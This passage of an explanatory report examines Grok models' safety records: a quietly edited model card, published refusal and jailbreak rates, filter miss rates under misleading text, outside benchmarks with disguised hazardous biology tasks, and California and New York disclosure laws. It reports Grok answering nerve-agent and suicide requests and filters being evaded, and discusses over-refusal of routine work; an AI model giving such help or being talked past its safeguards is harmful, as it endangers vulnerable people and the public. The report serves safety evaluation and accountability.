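According to AI Lab Watch, which preserved the text, xAI also credited the UK AI Security Institute in the first version of the model card. The Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was credited with assessing Grok 4's ability to help with chemical and biological weapons and to carry out cyberattacks. On 21 or 22 August, xAI removed the Institute's name and the paragraph about its findings. It did not announce the change or update the card's date of 20 August. xAI kept the claim that "third-party testing" had found Grok 4 weaker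 at hacking than a human professional, but no longer named the tester.

The lost paragraph contained the most important outside judgement in the card. According to xAI's summary, the Institute found that Grok 4 without safeguards posed "a plausible risk" of helping a non-expert create a chemical or biological weapon, much like other leading models at the time. No specialist had publicly assessed the July answers, so this was the closest thing to an expert view of whether Grok 4's chemistry could help an attacker. The finding is still second-hand, and xAI's summary gives no details of the tests.

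Stein-Perlman found the removal "somewhat suspicious" but did not know the reason. The Institute may have objected to being named. When a member of Parliament asked whether the Institute had assessed Grok before launch, the technology minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) replied in a written answer headed *Grok* that, for commercial and security reasons, the government does not give a running commentary on which models the Institute tests. He repeated the point in March in a second answer, also headed *Grok* (Narayan, 2026). Such a policy would explain the removal, though Narayan did not confirm this in either answer. Nothing in the episode suggests that the findings were wrong.

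### What refusals are worth

Some people who take AI risk very seriously thought the argument about refusals was beside the point. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, commented under Eleventhsavi0r's post that people should stop confusing the causes of existential risk with "brand safety". He thought the danger of a system built like today's depends mainly on its capability. He argued that anyone can get hideous text out of a model that has had no refusal training, and that suppressing such text does not affect whether a later system might disempower and kill everyone. He regretted that Musk was building frontier models at all, but did not think their ugly answers made this worse.

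A more practical argument is that the information is available elsewhere. Stein-Perlman himself considered misuse through a company's own service a relatively small problem. In his view, a developer only has to avoid adding to what people can already get from freely downloadable, weakly protected or stolen models. He also expected everyone to notice before misuse became catastrophic, while companies could still withdraw their models. He worried more about model theft and AI systems that pursue their own goals. In *AI #131 Part 2* (2025), thezvi called the card "profoundly unserious" but presumed that Grok 4 was not creating any substantial catastrophic risk. He worried that xAI might not notice in time if a future model did.

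Eleventhsavi0r agreed that Grok 4 posed no existential risk yet, but told Habryka that such answers could push a person in crisis towards suicide. Making a model harder to jailbreak makes those answers at least somewhat harder to get. Habryka looked at an example and replied that he was glad the model had answered straightforwardly, since he did not want it applying its own sense of propriety, and that he did not see anyone being seriously harmed by those particular instructions. His argument about existential risk, even if entirely right, does not answer the concern about suicide, which is a grave harm whether or not it affects the fate of humanity. One harmless-looking example is also weak evidence of what a long conversation might do to somebody already in despair.

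Another commenter, Igor, conceded that capability matters more than refusals, but thought the nerve-agent answers suggested that xAI was more negligent than other companies. Habryka disagreed, replying that "ignoring safety theater is not negligence," meaning that a company isn't negligent for skipping refusals if they do nothing about the risk in question.

That was a coherent defence of xAI in July, but it no longer held in August, when the company said that it relied on its safeguards. In the framework, xAI acknowledged that advanced models without safeguards could make it easier to develop chemical and biological weapons, and in the model card it based its finding of low risk on the policy and the filters. A later reply in the LessWrong thread argued that if the safeguards did not work, xAI had failed at a basic safety measure it had itself attempted, and either did not know this or was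 not telling the truth about it. The same reply granted that xAI would have looked better if it had openly dismissed such measures as theatre.

xAI had told the public that Grok 4's knowledge was dangerous enough to need filtering, and for at least part of the following week the filters let through a plain request for a nerve agent. This weakened another defence the company could have made, that the knowledge would not help a beginner much in a laboratory. The trial by Hong and colleagues would later have given that defence some support.

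## Later Grok models and outside tests, to December 2026

After August 2025 xAI generally published a system card with each new model, though in July 2026 it again began selling a major model before publishing the card. It is harder to judge whether xAI also fixed the weak refusals. The company's own figures are mostly good, but it kept changing its tests, and outsiders who tested later models got worse results than the company did.

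### When the cards came out

xAI dated its card for Grok 4 Fast, a cheaper relative of Grok 4, 19 September 2025, and its card for Grok 4.1 17 November. Those are also the days on which it announced the two models. It dated the Grok 4.20 card 7 April 2026 and wrote there that the model was already publicly available, so the card may have followed the release.

Grok 4.5 came out six days before its model card, compared with a six-week delay for Grok 4. The company, by then trading as SpaceXAI, made the model available to developers on 8 July 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Some reports give 9 July, the date Musk had announced for public access, as PYMNTS's *SpaceX Readies Expansion of Grok AI Model* (2026) notes. The first version of SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated 14 July. In the meantime, Park (2026) complained in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* that the model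 had arrived without a card or any safety results. Park's outlet, Forkast, is a weak source, but the date on the card supports the complaint.

The next card was dated 12 August, the day Grok 4.6 was released, according to *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6* (Hall, 2026). SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) gives the same date for the European launch. Grok 4.7 followed on 21 September with "safety upgrades", according to *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026).

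### Answer rates that cannot be compared

The table shows the answer rates the company published, in percent. Ranges cover different versions of a model, such as those with and without reasoning, and different placements of the jailbreak.

| Model | Harmful chat requests | With a jailbreak | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0 | 0 to 1 | 8 to 10 |
| Grok 4.1 | 5 to 7 | 0 to 2 | 4 to 14 |
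| Grok 4.20 | 0 | 0 to 2 | 30 |
| Grok 4.5 | 1.1 | 0.73 | not given |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.93 | 0.04 | not given |

The rise in harmful answers at Grok 4.1 partly reflects the correction of a testing mistake. *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) disclosed that in xAI's earlier tests "only the English prompts were evaluated". xAI had said in August that the test covered six languages, but the near-zero rates for Grok 4 applied to English alone. With all six languages included, Grok 4.1 answered 7 percent of harmful requests when it reasoned first and 5 percent when it didn't. xAI warned that these figures could not be compared with the old ones. It gave no separate English figure for Grok 4.1, so outsiders can't tell how much of the rise came from the other languages and how much from the new model.

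Grok 4.1 also answered fewer requests with a jailbreak than without one, probably because standard jailbreaks are easy to recognise and make a model more likely to refuse. If so, a low answer rate on the jailbreak test is weak evidence of how the model responds to plain requests, which are mostly what Eleventhsavi0r used in July 2025.

By April the rate for plain requests was back to zero. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) calls it a "violation rate" and describes the test set as the same multilingual one. However, Grok 4.20 carried out 30 percent of the harmful tasks in AgentHarm, the public test of models that use tools, about twice the share for the developers' version of Grok 4. xAI wrote that the model "refuses most requests" on this test, which is accurate but puts the result favorably. The company left AgentHarm out of the next two system cards.

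A second test in the Grok 4.20 card also gave much higher rates than the single requests did. xAI used an automated tool to build detailed scenarios that pressured the model, and counted how often it cooperated with misuse. In chat, Grok 4 did so in 19 percent of cases, Grok 4.1 in 33 percent and Grok 4.20 in 14 percent. When the system prompt encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20's rate was 32 percent, double that of Grok 4. xAI attributed this to the new model following system prompts more closely. This is a weakness in a product sold to developers, who write their own system prompts.

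### The filters and the move to training

xAI measured its filters for biological and chemical weapons separately only once, for Grok 4.1. It sent the filter single requests for restricted knowledge and counted those that got through. The filter missed 3 percent of the biology requests and none of the chemistry requests, to two decimals. When xAI added text designed to mislead the filter, the misses rose to 20 percent in biology and 12 percent in chemistry. A missed request does not necessarily get an answer, since the model behind the filter can still refuse, but these are high rates for a safeguard that exists to stop determined people.

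The Grok 4 Fast card mentions filters but gives no results for them. In the Grok 4.20 card, xAI repeated its earlier sentence that the filter refuses "almost all direct requests" in this area, but this time it gave no figures.

The more important change was in how xAI trained the models. In August 2025 it had relied mainly on the system prompt. It kept a fixed safety prompt for Grok 4 Fast, but trained the model on examples of correct refusals as well. It first trained Grok 4.20 on examples of reasoning about the refusal policy, then rewarded it for distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. Training is a sounder fix because refusals no longer depend on one block of text that a customer's instructions may undercut.

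### Grok 4.5 and the meaning of "sub-threshold"

With Grok 4.5, SpaceXAI for the first time published separate refusal rates for the topics that had caused alarm a year earlier. With all safeguards on, the model refused 96.7 percent of dangerous chemical requests and 97.9 percent of dangerous biological ones. The requests came from internal collections, written partly by people and partly by machine, and the company did not say how many there were. It also wrote that Grok 4.5 "may be augmented" with filters for these topics, so it is unclear whether every customer got the configuration it had tested.

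In a self-harm test that included longer conversations, Grok 4.5 failed to refuse or point the user towards help in 0.5 percent of cases. The earlier cards gave no rate for this. The figure is encouraging, but it did not cover the model behind the ordinary Grok chatbot, which a person in crisis might have used. When SpaceXAI published the figure, Grok 4.5 was available mainly to programmers and office workers, and the company planned to add it to its consumer apps later.

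SpaceXAI described Grok 4.5's dual-use knowledge as "solid but sub-threshold", meaning that it would give limited practical help to someone already trained. The model scored 65.5 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, about three times the expert average, and 87.3 percent on the multiple-choice chemistry test. In November 2025 xAI had published an expert score of 43 percent for the chemistry test and said that it introduced filters in response to such results.

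It is unclear which threshold Grok 4.5 fell below. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 30 December, sets no limit for any test of weapons knowledge, including virology and chemistry. Its only numerical limit for biological and chemical weapons, carried over from August, is an answer rate of less than 1 in 20, and xAI wrote that it planned to add others. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) nevertheless cites the framework as the document that "defines the capability thresholds". The company may have revised the framework in the meantime, but readers cannot use the December text to check the claim that Grok 4.5 fell below a threshold.

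The company also gave two accounts of how it obtained the scores. In the 14 July version, it wrote that the chemistry and biology multiple-choice tests were run with safeguards on. In the revised card of 20 July, it wrote that the tests in that chapter were run without safeguards unless otherwise stated, but it reported the same scores. The difference matters because refusals can make a model score lower than its knowledge would allow.

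### What a 3.3 percent failure rate means

A model that refuses 96.7 percent of dangerous chemical requests answers the other 3.3 percent, which is within the limit of 1 in 20, if that limit applies to this test. If someone makes twenty attempts, each with an independent 3.3 percent chance of success, the chance of getting at least one answer is about 49 percent (1 − 0.967²⁰).

Real attempts are not independent, so the calculation for twenty tries can overstate or understate the chance of getting an answer. The 3.3 percent may come from a few requests that the model always answers while it refuses the rest every time, in which case repeating a request would make no difference. A person who learns from each refusal will do better than the calculation suggests. Monitoring reduces the chance of success, since a company that notices repeated attempts can close the account. SpaceXAI says it watches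 for such patterns across sessions and users.

### Grok 4.6 and disguised biology tasks

SpaceXAI reported that Grok 4.6 refused every dangerous biological and chemical request in the same internal collections. How strong this evidence is depends on the number of requests tested. With 100 requests, for example, a model with a true failure rate of 3 percent would still have about a 5 percent chance of refusing them all.

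Some other results were worse than Grok 4.5's. On StrongREJECT, a public set of harmful requests, the answer rate rose from 1.5 to 3.9 percent, though it fell from 0.73 to 0.04 percent on the company's own collection of jailbreaks. The published self-harm failure rate rose from 0.5 to 0.84 percent, but SpaceXAI now also counted it as a failure if the model refused without directing the user to help or missed an implied crisis. This is a better test, but it makes the small rise hard to interpret.

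The biology software company LatchBio then tested Grok 4.6 on harder material. Its refusal benchmark mixes routine research tasks with others that look routine but conceal a hazard, for instance in a mislabelled data file. A model does well if it refuses the disguised tasks and completes the routine ones. According to SpaceXAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026), Grok 4.6 refused 59.2 percent of the 46 disguised tasks on average and completed 64.8 percent of the routine ones.

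Grok 4.6 had the best combined score of any model LatchBio had tested, and was the only one above 50 percent on both measures. LatchBio also found that nearly all its refusals came from the model's own reasoning, whereas other developers' models relied mostly on separate filters. In one case Grok detected that an innocent cover story did not match the attached file, and refused. These findings are the strongest outside evidence that the company had fixed more than the system prompt.

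Grok 4.6 refused every dangerous request in SpaceXAI's collections but failed to refuse about four in ten of LatchBio's, probably because LatchBio hid the danger. SpaceXAI claimed that Grok 4.6 refused dangerous tasks "more reliably than any other frontier system tested", but LatchBio's account supports this only for the combined score, since a model can refuse more of the disguised tasks by refusing routine work too.

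The result is for the latest version available after the release, which LatchBio called a significant improvement on the versions of Grok 4.6 it had tested earlier. LatchBio did not say whether customers had used those earlier versions. The benchmark covers viruses, bacteria and toxins, so it does not directly test the model's guidance on nerve agents.

### Broader comparisons

Grok 4.3, an earlier model, scored well behind the best of its rivals in a wider test. In *AIR-BENCH Live*, Naphade and colleagues (2026) derived 335 kinds of risk from company policies and government rules and sent 14 models 2,680 requests in four languages. Half of the requests included an appeal to authority, such as a claim of official backing. An OpenAI model graded each reply 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive answer and 0 for full compliance.

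Grok 4.3 averaged 0.72, fourth among the 14 models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored a perfect 1.00, and Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.89. Grok 4.3 scored 0.83 on suicide and self-injury and 0.76 on weapons, where Haiku scored 0.98 and Meta's older Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.85. Because partial answers earn half a point, Grok 4.3's weapons score means it gave at least a partial answer to between 24 and 48 percent of the weapons requests. Those requests covered weapons of all kinds, and the study does not report results for chemical weapons separately.

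OpenAI's and Anthropic's filters blocked every request before it reached the model, so the two perfect scores do not show how GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8 would have replied. *AIR-BENCH Live* also did not measure how many harmless requests the filters block. Whether the filter or the model stops a request hardly matters to someone seeking dangerous help, because the request fails either way, but it may matter a lot to a legitimate researcher.

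Grok 4.3 scored 0.72 both in English and across all four languages, while most models without perfect scores did slightly worse outside English. This outside result is useful given the mistake xAI had found in its earlier testing, but it covers a later model and only Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese besides English.

*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) ran 46 tests on more than 120 models with the developers' filters left on, to measure what users encounter. The tests cover jailbreaks, refusals of harmless questions, privacy, bias and insecure code. A model's safety on one kind of harm did not reliably carry over to others, which is a good reason to distrust the single average for all crimes that xAI published before July 2026. Models with stronger safeguards also tended to refuse more harmless questions, a trade-off that LatchBio's combined score is meant to capture.

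### What the law now requires

When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, its public promises on safety reporting were voluntary. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also known as SB 53, changed this in January 2026. A large developer must publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. It must also publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The report must summarise the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks and the role of outside evaluators.

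xAI wrote that its December framework complies with the Act. The wording on disclosure is softer than the law's, since xAI still only "may publish" several kinds of information and promises to share benchmark results with "relevant audiences" at major releases. The framework also contains the surprising statement that xAI's models "naturally tend to refuse malicious requests even without any safety-specific training data". SplxAI's tests of July 2025, in which Grok 4 scored close to zero without a system prompt, are hard to square with this.

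The six-day delay in publishing Grok 4.5's card may therefore have broken the law as well as custom. SpaceXAI called the model the first of a new family, so it would be difficult to present as a minor update. If the card was the transparency report that California requires, it was late. The company may still have complied if it put the required information elsewhere on its website at launch.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

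California's SB 53 covers only part of what went wrong in July 2025. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Its list of causes includes expert-level help with a chemical weapon. Advice on suicide given to one person at a time does not meet the definition, so the law does not require a developer to assess that danger in its report on a new model.
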